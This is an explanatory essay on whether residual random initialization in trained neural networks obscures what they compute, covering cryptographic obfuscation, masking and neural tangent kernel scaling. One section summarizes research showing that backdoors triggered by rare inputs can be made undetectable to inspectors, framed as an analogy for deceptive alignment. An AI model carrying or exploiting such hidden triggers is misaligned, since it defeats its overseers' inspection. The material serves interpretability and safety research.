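# Leftover random initialization in trained neural networks: does it hide what a network computes?

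## Random starting weights and the randomness used to hide programs

An artificial neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Software first sets the weights at random, and training then adjusts them in many small steps until the network does its task well. A trained network may therefore still contain much of its initial randomness. Cryptographers deliberately add randomness to programs so that people who have the code cannot work out how it operates. The leftover randomness in a network could similarly hide the learned computation from someone examining the weights to check what the network does, or it could be noise that an analyst can remove.

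### How a network comes by its weights

A network processes data in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix W, a rectangular table of weights. Each row of the table holds the weights of one neuron, which multiplies each input by the corresponding weight and adds up the results. The layer then applies a simple nonlinear rule to each sum, such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The number of neurons in a layer is its width, n. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs has a million weights.

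The weights need values before training can begin. Neurons that start out identical compute the same sum, receive the same corrections and remain copies of one another, so the software sets the weights randomly. It draws each one independently, usually from a bell curve centered on zero, with a narrower spread for wider layers so that signals neither grow too large nor shrink toward zero as they pass through the network. The resulting matrix, W0, is the initialization.

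A computer's random draws normally come from a generator that stretches one short number, the seed, into a long stream of values. The procedure is deterministic, so anyone with the seed and the code can regenerate W0 exactly. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) uses the standard cryptographic definition of "pseudorandom", in which a generator turns n random bits into a larger number m of bits, and no efficient algorithm can tell the result from m truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, and "negligible" means smaller than one over any polynomial. The stream is still far from literally random, since at most 2ⁿ of the 2ᵐ possible outputs can occur, and an attacker with unlimited time could try every seed. Most generators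 in machine-learning software are designed for speed and good statistics and carry no cryptographic guarantee, but ordinary statistical tests can't distinguish their output from independent noise.

Training then changes the weights by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones on a batch of examples. Calculus gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The software moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The total change is the update, ΔW, so that

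trained weights = W0 + ΔW.

This decomposition holds for every network by definition, but it leaves open how large each part is and whether anyone can tell the parts apart. Many training recipes also apply weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below one at each step, so the initial random values gradually fade. The residual initialization is whatever remains of those values in the trained weights, whether or not decay has shrunk them.

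### What it means to hide a program

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still works but its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation*, trace the idea to a 1984 contest for deliberately unreadable C code and divide the field in two. Software engineers scramble names, instructions and control flow, which slows attackers down but offers no guarantee. Cryptographers work on idealized programs such as circuits (networks of elementary logic gates) and try to prove that an attacker learns nothing beyond a stated minimum.

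The most natural minimum for obfuscated code to reveal is the program's input-output behavior. Under the "virtual black box" definition, anything an attacker can efficiently compute from the obfuscated code could also be computed by someone who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a 2001 paper. A simplified version of their counterexample is a program that contains a secret password and a secret answer. If the input is the password, the program returns the answer. If the input is another program, it runs that program on the password and prints both secrets if the result is the right answer. Anyone with a working copy of the code, however scrambled, can therefore get the secrets by running the copy with itself as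 the input. Someone limited to submitting inputs will not guess the password and has no program to submit that would return the right answer.

"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" describes its counterexample as somewhat contrived. The counterexample rules out a universal obfuscator but doesn't show that any particular useful program is impossible to hide. If problems such as factoring are as hard as cryptographers believe, the impossibility result holds even for very simple programs, such as constant-depth circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate adds up weighted inputs and switches on when the sum is high enough, so such a circuit is in effect a shallow neural network with on-off neurons.

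Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. Take two circuits C₁ and C₂ that have the same size k and give the same output on every input. An obfuscator O meets the definition if, for every efficient test A,

|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ α(k),

where α is negligible. An inspector who receives one of the two obfuscated circuits cannot tell which original it came from.

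This guarantee doesn't specify anything that stays hidden. An obfuscator with unlimited time could satisfy it by always publishing the alphabetically first circuit that computes the function, and that circuit might be perfectly readable. But a short argument in the same paper shows that an efficient iO hides at least as much as any other method, given some allowance for size. Let O′ be any other obfuscator. Its output O′(C) computes the same function as C padded with useless gates to the same size, so applying iO to either circuit gives results that look the same. Anything an attacker could learn from the iO version of padded C, they could therefore learn from O′(C) by applying iO to it themselves. Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2013), in *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits*, regard this "best-possible" property as perhaps the strongest philosophical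 case for iO.

For twelve years nobody knew how to achieve indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) efficiently for general circuits. Garg and colleagues supplied the first candidate, but it and its successors rested on new assumptions, and cryptanalysts broke several of them. Jain and colleagues then derived iO from four assumptions with a long history in other uses. Most cryptographers now believe that iO exists. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) describe security against quantum computers as the main open problem, since the lattice-based candidates rely on non-standard assumptions, many of them already broken. PSE, a cryptography group in the Ethereum community, set a target in its roadmap of obfuscating programs with inputs of 64 bits or more by the third quarter of 2026, and described this as the first practical iO beyond the scale of a lookup table.

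### Why this troubles people who inspect networks

iO does not have to be practical to limit what inspection can achieve. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, made the limit precise with a game about backdoors, alterations that make a program misbehave on a rare input called the trigger. An attacker picks an honest program f. Chance picks a trigger x\*. The attacker then writes f\*, which agrees with f almost everywhere but gives a different answer on x\*. A defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f\* with the trigger, in both cases with the full code, and must decide which of the two it is.

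If iO and one-way functions (a basic cryptographic tool) exist, no efficient defender does noticeably better than a coin toss on circuits of polynomial size. The attacker starts from a pseudorandom function, a program that uses a secret key K to produce random-looking answers, and obfuscates it to get f. To build f\*, they "puncture" the key by removing the information that determines the answer at x\*, which leaves all other answers intact. Then they write a wrong answer for x\* directly into the program and obfuscate the result.

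The proof uses an intermediate program that contains the punctured key and the correct answer at x\*. This program computes the same function as f, so iO makes the two indistinguishable. Replacing the correct answer with the wrong one is also undetectable to anyone who has only the punctured key, because to them the answer at x\* looks like a random bit. A defender who has the original key K can detect the change by computing the correct answer at x\* and comparing it with the program's output.

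Neural networks are about as expressive as circuits, so in the worst case an inspector can read all of a network's weights and learn nothing useful from them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where Christiano, Hilton and their co-authors did this work, accepts this and asks whether ordinary training produces such networks. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce their construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained model is obfuscated in some looser sense. Barak and colleagues joked that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs", and ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* supports the looser claim from experience, since most trained networks remain opaque to the people who study them even without an adversary.

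The answer matters to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) because its plan for making AI systems safe depends on finding explanations of what networks do. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the hopeful argument that if an explanation took no more parameters than the model, a search could look for both at once, and each small change to the model would require no larger a change to the explanation. The post also notes that explanations are not always smaller than the model. The rules of the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, fit in perhaps 200 bits, but a regularity in its behavior may depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. A later post by ARC's executive director, *Returning to ARC*, describes the plan as a bet that explaining a behavior is not much harder than finding it, and puts the odds at less than 50-50. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* treats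 analysis of the finished weights as hopeless in the worst case and proposes watching training instead.

These arguments concern trained networks as a whole, not the initialization in particular. But obfuscators rely on random numbers, and a trained network contains many of them, left over from its starting weights W0. If training produces anything like an obfuscated program, these leftover numbers are an obvious place to look for what hides the computation.

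### What a mask does

Garg and colleagues build their obfuscator around a technique that Joe Kilian introduced in 1988. They first turn the program into a chain of matrices, using a theorem of David Barrington. Each step of the chain has two 5×5 matrices, one for each value of a particular input bit. To run the program, one picks the matrix that matches the input at each step and multiplies the chosen matrices in order. The product is the identity matrix for one answer and a different matrix for the other. A circuit of depth d needs at most 4ᵈ steps.

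Anyone who sees these matrices can study the program step by step. Kilian addressed this by inserting a random invertible matrix and its inverse between adjacent matrices. For a chain of two, the obfuscator draws a random R and publishes M₁·R and R⁻¹·M₂ in place of M₁ and M₂. The product is still M₁·R·R⁻¹·M₂ = M₁·M₂. R is a mask, meaning randomness that scrambles the individual matrices but cancels out of their product.

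The effect is just as clear with single numbers in arithmetic modulo 7, which keeps only the remainder after division by 7. If the secret parts are 3 and 5, their product is 15, which leaves 1. If the mask is 2, its inverse is 4, because 2·4 = 8 leaves 1. The published parts are then 3·2 = 6 and 4·5 = 20, which leaves 6. A user who multiplies the published parts gets 6·6 = 36, which leaves 1, the same result as the secret parts give.

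The published pair reveals only the product of the secret parts. With a different mask from 1 to 6, the pair would have been (1,1), (2,4), (3,5), (4,2) or (5,3), and all six possible pairs are equally likely for any secret parts that multiply to 1. Kilian's lemma is the matrix version of this result. *Powerful Primitives in the Bounded Quantum Storage Model* (2023) uses it to simulate the matrices along a masked program's path for one input, given only the program's output on that input.

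The protection ends once an attacker sees more than one path, and an obfuscated program that people can run on many inputs has to offer many. Suppose the first step uses 3 if the input bit is 0 and 4 if it is 1. Both options must fit the same second part, so both get the same mask, 2. The published values are 3·2 = 6 and 4·2 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7. Dividing 6 by 1 gives 6, and so does dividing 3 by 4 modulo 7. The mask cancels in the division, so the attacker learns the ratio of the secret numbers.

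Garg and colleagues list other attacks. An attacker can compare partial products for two inputs, or use the matrix for "bit is 0" at one step and the matrix for "bit is 1" at another step that reads the same bit. The repaired scheme uses extra random entries and special vectors at both ends to block comparisons of partial products, and random multipliers to spoil any run that treats an input bit inconsistently. The obfuscator also encodes every matrix entry before publishing it, so that users can do little more than multiply the chain through and test whether the result is zero. The masks hide the program only in combination with that encoding, whose security is a hardness assumption.

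### Where the comparison strains

A trained network has no such encoding. Anyone who has the weights can read them at full precision, run the network on any input, stop it partway and do any arithmetic on the intermediate results. Attackers with this access can break a program protected only by masks, so if a network did resist analysis, the reason would have to be something other than masks.

The two kinds of randomness also differ in when they are chosen and whether they cancel. An obfuscator starts with the finished program and chooses masks that suit it and cancel out. In a neural network, software draws W0 before there is anything to hide. Nothing is set up to cancel W0, so the network computes every output with W0 + ΔW. Masks like Kilian's could rarely be used in a network anyway, because most layers are separated by a nonlinear function that a general matrix R cannot pass through.

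The learned change ΔW depends on the starting weights W0. Gradient descent computes ΔW by running the network, W0 included, and the correction to each weight depends on the current values of the others. This dependence is a reason to doubt that W0 is plain noise, like static added to a clean recording, because such noise is independent of the signal.

A network with two weights, a and b, shows that the starting weights can reverse the sign of the training update without changing the function learned. The network multiplies its input by a·b, and the task is to make that product 1. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a. If a starts at 0.5 and b at 1, training with very small steps ends near a = 0.83 and b = 1.20, so the update is (+0.33, +0.20). If a starts at −0.5 and b at −1, the initial function is the same, and training ends near a = −0.83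 and b = −1.20. The final function is also the same, but the update is (−0.33, −0.20).

Each update produces the learned function only when added to its own network's starting weights. Alone, 0.33 and 0.20 multiply to about 0.07. Added to the other network's starting weights, they give a product of about 0.13. Added to their own, they give 1, which is the sum of four terms: 0.50 from the starting weights alone, 0.10 and 0.33 from one starting weight times one update, and 0.07 from the updates alone. Most of the learned change comes from the two mixed terms. Nobody designed this to hide the function, and with only two weights it doesn't, but an analyst who looked only at the updates would see two opposite sets of numbers for the same function.

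Whether networks with millions of weights behave like this may depend on how they train. In the lazy regime, their internal features stay close to those set by the starting weights W0, while in the feature-learning regime, training changes them substantially.

### Three tests

The comparison with masks is useful because it raises three questions that evidence can answer. For a true mask, the answer to each is definite.

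To test whether the learned function depends on the residual initialization, an experimenter can remove the residual, or replace it with a fresh random draw, and measure what the network still does. Removing a mask from one factor but not from its neighbor breaks the program. For example, it computes 3 times 6, which is 4 modulo 7, when the answer should be 1. Removing noise leaves performance unchanged or improves it. But a failure after removal does not prove that the residual was hiding anything. The two-weight network also fails, because it uses its starting weights in its computation.

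*Can an analyst without the seed tell W0 and ΔW apart?* With a single masked pair, even an attacker with unlimited computing power cannot. For a network, it depends on whether the update has a structure that random matrices almost never have, and on whether an efficient method can find that structure. The first condition can hold without the second, since theorists know of patterns planted in random data that are certainly present but that no fast algorithm seems able to find. An analyst may also succeed partially, recovering the strongest features of the update but losing the faint ones in the random background.

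Anyone who learns the seed behind a mask can recover the secret at once. If the mask was 2, they multiply the published 6 by 4, get 24, and read off the secret 3. With a network, the seed gives W0, and one subtraction gives ΔW. If the network then becomes much easier to understand, the initialization was hiding part of what it computes. If ΔW is as hard to understand as the full weights, the difficulty lies in what the network learned. Knowing the whole training process is a separate, stronger kind of knowledge. Alignment Research Center observes that a short program and a random seed are in principle enough to specify everything about AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which learned without outside training data. But that description works by repeating the whole training run, which leaves the analyst with the same unexplained weights and a complete record of how they came about.

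## Scaling theory: how far weights move from their starting point

In the two-weight network, most of the learned change came from products of a starting weight and an update. To find out whether large networks behave the same way, theorists calculate how the update ΔW compares in size with W0 as the width n grows. The result depends on how the programmer scales the output and step sizes with width. Some choices lead to the lazy regime and others to feature learning. For the lazy regime, a short calculation shows exactly how the update depends on the starting weights.

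### Training as a linear problem

Collect all the weights into one long list θ, with starting values θ0, and let f(x; θ) be the network's output on an input x. For small changes to the weights, calculus gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0) · (θ − θ0).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ0) contains the rate at which the output on x changes as each weight grows. The dot product multiplies each rate by the change in its weight and adds up the results. The right-hand side is the linearized network. Its output is linear in the weights, but it can still learn complicated functions of x because the rates vary with x in complicated ways.

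In the two-weight network, which multiplies its input by a·b, the gradient at the starting point (0.5, 1) is (1, 0.5) for the input 1. The linearized output is 0.5 + 1·Δa + 0.5·Δb. Gradient descent moves along the direction (1, 0.5) until this output reaches 1, which takes an update of (0.4, 0.2). The real network's update was (0.33, 0.20). Applying the linearized update to the real network gives 0.9·1.2 = 1.08 instead of 1, because linearization ignores the product of the two weight changes, 0.4·0.2 = 0.08.

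A network is in the lazy regime if this approximation stays accurate until training ends. Suppose it does, and suppose that training minimizes half the sum of squared errors on m examples with inputs xᵢ and targets yᵢ. Each step then adds

η Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ)) ∇f(xᵢ; θ0)

to the weights, where η is the step size. The errors in brackets shrink as training goes on, but the gradients stay fixed at their initial values. Adding up all the steps gives

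θ − θ0 = Σᵢ cᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ0),

where cᵢ is η times the sum of all the errors on example i during training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give a formula for the whole path, so one can calculate the weights at any moment without running the training.

The update is thus a weighted sum of gradients taken at the starting point. Even if a lazy network has a billion weights, W0, the training inputs and m coefficients determine every change to them. Anyone who has the seed and the training inputs can compute the gradients and solve for the coefficients. Without W0, the update is a billion numbers with no obvious pattern, because a different draw of W0 would have produced different gradients and so a different update.

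Substituting the update into the linearized network gives

f(x; θ) = f(x; θ0) + Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ0) · ∇f(x′; θ0).

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is large when the same weight changes would move the outputs on x and x′ together, so it measures the similarity of the two inputs under the untrained network. Each training example shifts the output on x in proportion to its similarity to x.

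Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved that as the width goes to infinity, K approaches a fixed function that depends on the depth, the nonlinearity and the spread of the initial weights, but not on the particular random draw. They also proved that K stays constant during training in this limit. The seed then affects the learned function only through the initial output f(x; θ0), although it still affects every individual weight. Interpreting the weight update therefore requires the details of W0, even though they have little effect on what the network learns.

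### How output scaling selects the regime

A network with one hidden layer shows why width makes training lazy. Its output is a sum over n neurons, usually multiplied by 1/√n, which keeps a sum of n random contributions at "order 1", meaning it neither grows nor shrinks with width. Each neuron then affects the output at a rate of about 1/√n. Training moves all the neurons at once, each in a helpful direction, so a movement of only 1/√n per neuron changes the output by n · 1/√n · 1/√n = 1. The terms that linearization ignores involve the square of the movement and add up to n · 1/√n · 1/n = 1/√n, which vanishes as the network gets wider.

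With a factor of 1/n, each neuron's rate is 1/n, so the neurons must move by order 1 to change the output by the same amount. The ignored terms now add up to n · 1/n · 1 = 1 at any width, so the linear approximation fails and the neurons end up responding to different things than they did at the start.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, coined the term "lazy training" and showed that it has less to do with width than with scale. Training is lazy when the loss can fall a long way before the gradients change much. For squared error they derive the condition that

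(distance from the target) · (curvature) / (gradient size)²

is much smaller than 1. Multiplying a model's output by a factor α multiplies its curvature by α and its squared gradient by α². If the initial output is zero, the distance from the target stays the same, so the whole expression shrinks as 1/α. Almost any smooth model becomes lazy when α is large enough, and its weights then move by an amount proportional to 1/α.

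In their survey *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) reproduce a simple demonstration of this. A network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" network with three. When α = 0.1, the neurons' weights grow and gather around the teacher's three directions. When α = 30, the weights hardly move, though the loss still falls. An analyst could infer the teacher's structure from the first set of trained weights, while the second set still looks like its random initialization.

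Geiger, Spigler and colleagues located the boundary in deeper networks by experiment in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019). They trained networks with three hidden layers to classify pictures of clothing, varying α over eleven orders of magnitude. The regime changed at an α proportional to 1/√n. Their networks already contained a factor of 1/√n, so the combined factor is proportional to 1/n, as in the calculation above. They also trained 20 networks from different random starts in each setting. In both regimes, the variance of the output across starts fell in proportion to 1/n, so networks with unrelated weights learned more similar functions as width increased.

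The hidden layers of a lazy network still contribute to learning. Jacot and colleagues note that the change in each hidden neuron's activity shrinks with width, but that together these changes have a significant effect. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that one can define features of a lazy network that evolve during training, even though each neuron's activity converges to its initial value. The disagreement is partly about the word "feature". Lazy networks don't learn features by the definition used here, which requires a layer's internal activity to change by an amount comparable to its size.

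### The same update in three measures

A typical weight matrix inside a deep network connects n neurons to n others. In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) worked out how large the update to such a matrix has to be for the network to learn features. They use two measures of size. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so it measures the total change in the weights when applied to an update. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector, so it measures how strongly the matrix can affect the next layer.

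The following table gives the results for an n×n layer. The last row follows from the paper's finding that, under the scaling of Jacot and colleagues, the update is √n times smaller than feature learning requires. The numbers in brackets are for n = 4,096, where √n = 64, and leave out constants that do not depend on width.

| Matrix | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Typical entry |
|---|---|---|---|
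| Initialization W0 | 1 (1) | √n (64) | 1/√n (0.016) |
| Feature-learning update | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1/n (0.00024) |
| Update under NTK scaling | 1/√n (0.016) | 1/√n (0.016) | 1/n^1.5 (0.000004) |

The entries of the feature-learning update are 64 times smaller than those of W0, but the update can stretch a vector about as much because the contributions of its entries can add up instead of mostly cancelling. Suppose all 4,096 inputs to a neuron equal 1. If each weight is randomly +0.016 or −0.016, most of the contributions cancel, and the sum is typically about 1 in size. If every weight is +0.00024, the sum is also about 1. If each weight were randomly +0.00024 or −0.00024, the sum would typically be only about 0.016 in size.

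Gradient descent produces this cooperation automatically. For a single training example, the gradient step on a layer is

−η g hᵀ,

where h is the list of inputs to the layer and g contains the rates at which the loss changes with the layer's outputs. This matrix responds to vectors that point along h and ignores everything perpendicular to it. It therefore has its full effect on the very input that produced it. The initial matrix W0 has no preferred direction and treats all inputs about equally.

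W0 is much larger in total size than the update in both regimes. At n = 4,096, a typical entry moves by about 1.6% of its initial size under feature learning and by about 0.02% under NTK scaling. Even under feature learning, W0 accounts for more than 99.9% of the sum of squares. Comparing the trained matrix with W0 entry by entry would suggest that little had happened in either network, which would be wrong for the feature-learning one. Closeness to the starting point can't show which regime a wide network was in or how much it learned.

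This applies to the square matrices in the middle of the network. The input layer has a fixed number of inputs per neuron and the output layer has a fixed number of outputs, so the effects of their entries can't combine across both dimensions in the same way. In the paper's table for a single row of n weights, such as an output layer with one output, a feature-learning update has the same order of size as the initial weights in every measure. An analyst looking for visible traces of learning would do better to start with the input and output layers.

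The difference in spectral norm matters for separating W0 from ΔW. A low-rank change to a random matrix becomes visible in the spectrum only when the change's spectral norm exceeds a threshold, which is about the size of the random matrix's own spectral norm. A feature-learning update has the same order of magnitude as this threshold, so it can cross it, while an update under NTK scaling falls further below it as the network gets wider.

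### A test across widths

Yang and colleagues compared NTK scaling with the maximal update parametrization (μP), a recipe for initial weights and step sizes that maintains feature learning at any width. Under each scaling, they trained networks with three layers of weights to tell airplanes from cars, using 200 images from the CIFAR-10 collection and widths from 16 to 4,096. Each network trained for 10,000 steps on the full set of images, which brought the average loss below 0.01 at every width.

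Under μP, the relative change in the second hidden layer's activity stayed roughly constant as width n grew, as did the change in the weight matrix measured by spectral norm. Under NTK scaling, both fell as 1/√n. But the relative change in the weights measured by Frobenius norm shrank with width even under μP.

Lee and colleagues had earlier trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative Frobenius change in the middle layers fell as 1/n, which matches the table's scaling for NTK networks (1/√n divided by √n). People often summarize such findings by saying that the weights of wide networks don't move. Yang and colleagues point out that this depends on the norm. In μP networks, for example, the relative change shrinks with width in the Frobenius norm but not in the spectral norm.

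### Updates of low rank

An update with a large spectral norm and a small Frobenius norm must act mainly in a few directions. The stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, measures roughly how many directions matter. It is 1 for a matrix that responds to a single direction and n for an n × n matrix that stretches all directions equally. An n × n matrix of Gaussian noise has a stable rank of about n/4.

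Yang and colleagues measured the stable rank of gradient steps in networks with hidden layers of width 300, again on CIFAR-10 images. A step computed from a batch of B examples is an average of B rank-one matrices, so with large batches its stable rank could have been as high as 300. It stayed below 10 even with large batches, and this was still true after training. A random matrix of that width would have a stable rank of about 75, so each step is very different from the matrix it modifies.

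These were single steps, and the total update is the sum of thousands of them. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that a sum of many low-rank matrices can have high rank. The rank of the sum depends on whether successive steps reuse the same directions. They do in one case that theorists can solve, that of deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) presents a theorem that if the target function has rank r, all the updates to each matrix in such a network stay within a space of 2r dimensions throughout training.

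*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares the total updates from fine-tuning real language models with random matrices of the same shapes. Fine-tuning is the extra training that adapts a finished model. In SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, the stable rank of an ordinary fine-tuning update was between 1% and 5% of its maximum, depending on the type of matrix, while that of the random matrices was between 25% and 41%. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the updates ranged from 3% to 25% and the random matrices from 25% to 54%, but every type of matrix was well below its own baseline. Fine-tuning is a favorable case because it starts from trained weights and is much shorter than the original training. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning is close to linear.

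How far weights move can depend heavily on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Muon, a recent optimizer, keeps a running sum of gradients for each matrix and adjusts it so that nearly all of its directions have equal strength. In *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026) list Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large language models trained this way. They tracked the running sums in models with 77 million to 2.8 billion weights. In the largest model, a single direction dominated each of the matrices they examined, often by a factor of ten or more, so the raw gradients were still highly concentrated. Muon removes that concentration before changing the weights.

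The weaker directions are useful. When Magakyan and colleagues kept only the strongest 10% of directions in each step, training became about 50% less efficient. Keeping the strongest half caused only a minor loss in performance. By contrast, AdamW, the older standard optimizer, has to build up a matrix from many low-rank steps, as *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) describes. In the paper's experiments, some matrices that started at zero were still gaining rank under AdamW when training ended.

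This undermines the table's second row for models trained with Muon. An n×n matrix whose singular values are all 1 has a Frobenius norm of √n and entries of about 1/√n, the same as W0. If Muon's steps add up to a total update with a similarly flat spectrum, that update will be comparable to the initialization by every measure. The network would have moved far from its starting point, but the update would no longer stand out from the initialization as a large change in a few directions.

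### Where the theory stops

The scaling laws describe what happens as the width grows while everything else, including the number of training steps, stays fixed. Yang and colleagues say their theory strictly covers only a small number of steps relative to the width, and that they were surprised it held so well after 10,000 steps. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) notes that μP ensures the right spectral norms across widths but does not guarantee them throughout training.

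For a layer of width 4,096, a typical entry of W0 is only 64 times as large as a typical entry of the update. If steps of 0.00024 all pushed a weight in the same direction, 64 of them would add up to its typical initial size. If their directions were random, it would take about 4,096. Large models train for many more steps than that, although the steps are usually smaller. The hidden constants can therefore easily outweigh the effect of width at the sizes people use.

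Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found that this part of the theory stops holding early in language model training. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, they measured the ratio of the relative change in a layer's output to the relative change in its weights. The theory predicts a ratio of about √n, which is why small entries can have large effects. In their LLaMA-style models, the ratio began near this value but quickly fell to about 1. After that, changing a layer's output by 1% required changing its weights by about 1%.

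They trace much of this to batch size. Each update combines a given example's contribution with those of many others. When the network's width is much larger than the batch size, the example's own contribution determines how the update affects it, and the update stays aligned with h. Their batches contained about a million tokens (pieces of text), while the layers had at most 6,144 inputs. At that ratio, interference from other examples dominates once their gradients are no longer strongly correlated. Weight decay also shrinks whatever is left of W0. How much of the starting point survives in a real language model therefore has to be measured.

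The lazy limit has a similar problem at finite width. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) reports that training an infinitely wide lazy network leaves the separation between classes in the hidden layer unchanged. When the width is instead proportional to the number of training examples, small shifts in individual weights add up to a definite change in that separation. Real networks are thus lazy to varying degrees, somewhere between the two limits.

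### Deleting the starting weights or subtracting the starting function

To remove W0, an analyst who knows it can either subtract it from the weights and run the network on ΔW alone, or run the trained and initial networks on the same input and subtract one output from the other. The two methods can give completely different functions.

Suppose a network has one input x and two neurons, each of which multiplies x by its weight and replaces negative results with zero. The output is the first neuron's value minus the second's. Both weights start at −3, so the neurons cancel and the initial output is zero for every x. Training then moves the first weight to −2.9.

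| | x = −1 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network (weights −2.9 and −3) | −0.1 | 0 |
| Initial network (weights −3 and −3) | 0 | 0 |
| Trained output minus initial output | −0.1 | 0 |
| Network with the update alone (weights 0.1 and 0) | 0 | 0.1 |

Subtracting the outputs recovers exactly what the network learned, but deleting W0 from the weights produces a function that responds to the wrong inputs and has the wrong sign. The first neuron's starting weight of −3 makes it active when x is negative, and the update of +0.1 slightly reduces its response there. With the starting weight deleted, the remaining weight of +0.1 makes the neuron active when x is positive. As in the two-weight network, the update can't be interpreted without W0.

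Linearization works perfectly in this example. At the starting point, the gradient with respect to the first weight is x for negative inputs and zero for positive ones. Multiplying it by 0.1 gives −0.1 at x = −1 and 0 at x = 1. An analyst who knows W0 can therefore treat a lazy network's learned function as a sum of separate contributions, one for each weight.

The linear formula fails for larger weight changes. Suppose training had moved the first weight from −3 to 2. The network would give −3 at x = −1 and 2 at x = 1, and subtracting the initial output of zero would still correctly give what training added. But the linear formula, with a change of 5, predicts −5 and 0, because it assumes that the neuron is still active only for negative inputs. In the feature-learning regime, an analyst who knows W0 can still calculate what training added to the output, but can no longer split it into a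 contribution from each weight.

Researchers use the subtraction of outputs in practice. Chizat and colleagues paired neurons with opposite output signs, as in the example, to make the initial output zero. In other experiments, they trained the difference between the network and its frozen initial copy. Geiger and colleagues did the same and found that without this subtraction, training failed to converge when α was much larger than 1.

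Ordinary networks have no such correction, so their output at the start of training is a random function. In the lazy regime, the formula of Lee and colleagues shows that training cancels this random output exactly on the training inputs and puts the target in its place. On an input that is dissimilar, under the kernel, to every training example, the random output stays as it was. This resembles a mask in that one part of the network cancels another, but Kilian's masks cancel on every input. Here the cancellation is complete only on the training inputs, and some of the initial randomness remains in the network's output on other inputs. Under μP, the initial output shrinks toward zero as the network gets wider, so there is little to cancel.

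## Measurements of how much of the starting point survives

Scaling theory predicts that individual weights in a wide network stay close to their starting values, but it leaves out weight decay and strictly applies only to short training runs. Researchers measure what survives in practice by comparing the trained weights with a saved copy of the initial ones.

### A letter stamped into the weights

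Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) made this comparison visible in *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*. They trained networks with two hidden layers to classify small images, including handwritten symbols of 369 kinds. Before training, they drew the weights between the hidden layers at random and set every weight outside a region shaped like the letter "a" to zero. When displayed as a picture, the weight matrix showed an "a" made of noise on a blank background.

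In a network with 512 neurons in each hidden layer, the letter was still clearly visible after 1,000 epochs (full passes through the training images). Networks with and without the stamp reached about the same loss. In a network with 256 neurons per layer, the loss fell for a while and then shot up, and the letter disappeared. The boundary was about 300 neurons per layer for this design and set of images, and wider networks never diverged.

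Jesus and colleagues also plotted each weight's final value against its initial value. In the wide networks, weights most often barely changed, so the peak of the plot followed a line with a slope close to 1 in every layer. Weights that started far from zero tended to move even farther from it.

These results fit the scaling theory, because wider networks needed smaller changes per weight to reach the same loss. The paper also suggests that gradient descent can find good solutions only near the random starting point, but small image classifiers trained by plain gradient descent are not enough evidence for that conclusion. The paper's description of the training mentions no weight decay, and the slope of 1 suggests there was none, because decay would have made the typical final value smaller than the initial one. With the step size of 0.1 and the roughly 1.2 million steps of the longest runs,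 even a weight decay of 0.0001 would have shrunk the initial values to less than a hundred-thousandth of their size.

### What weight decay leaves

The effect of weight decay on the initial values can be calculated from the training settings alone. At each step, the AdamW optimizer multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the decay setting, and then adds a correction based on the gradients. After T steps, the initial value has gone through T of these multiplications. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, write the result in a form equivalent to

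trained weights = c·W0 + U, where c = (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ)···(1 − η_Tλ).

U is the sum of all the corrections, each shrunk by the decay that came after it. Because ηλ is tiny, each factor is very close to exp(−ηλ), so

c ≈ exp(−λ Σ ηₜ).

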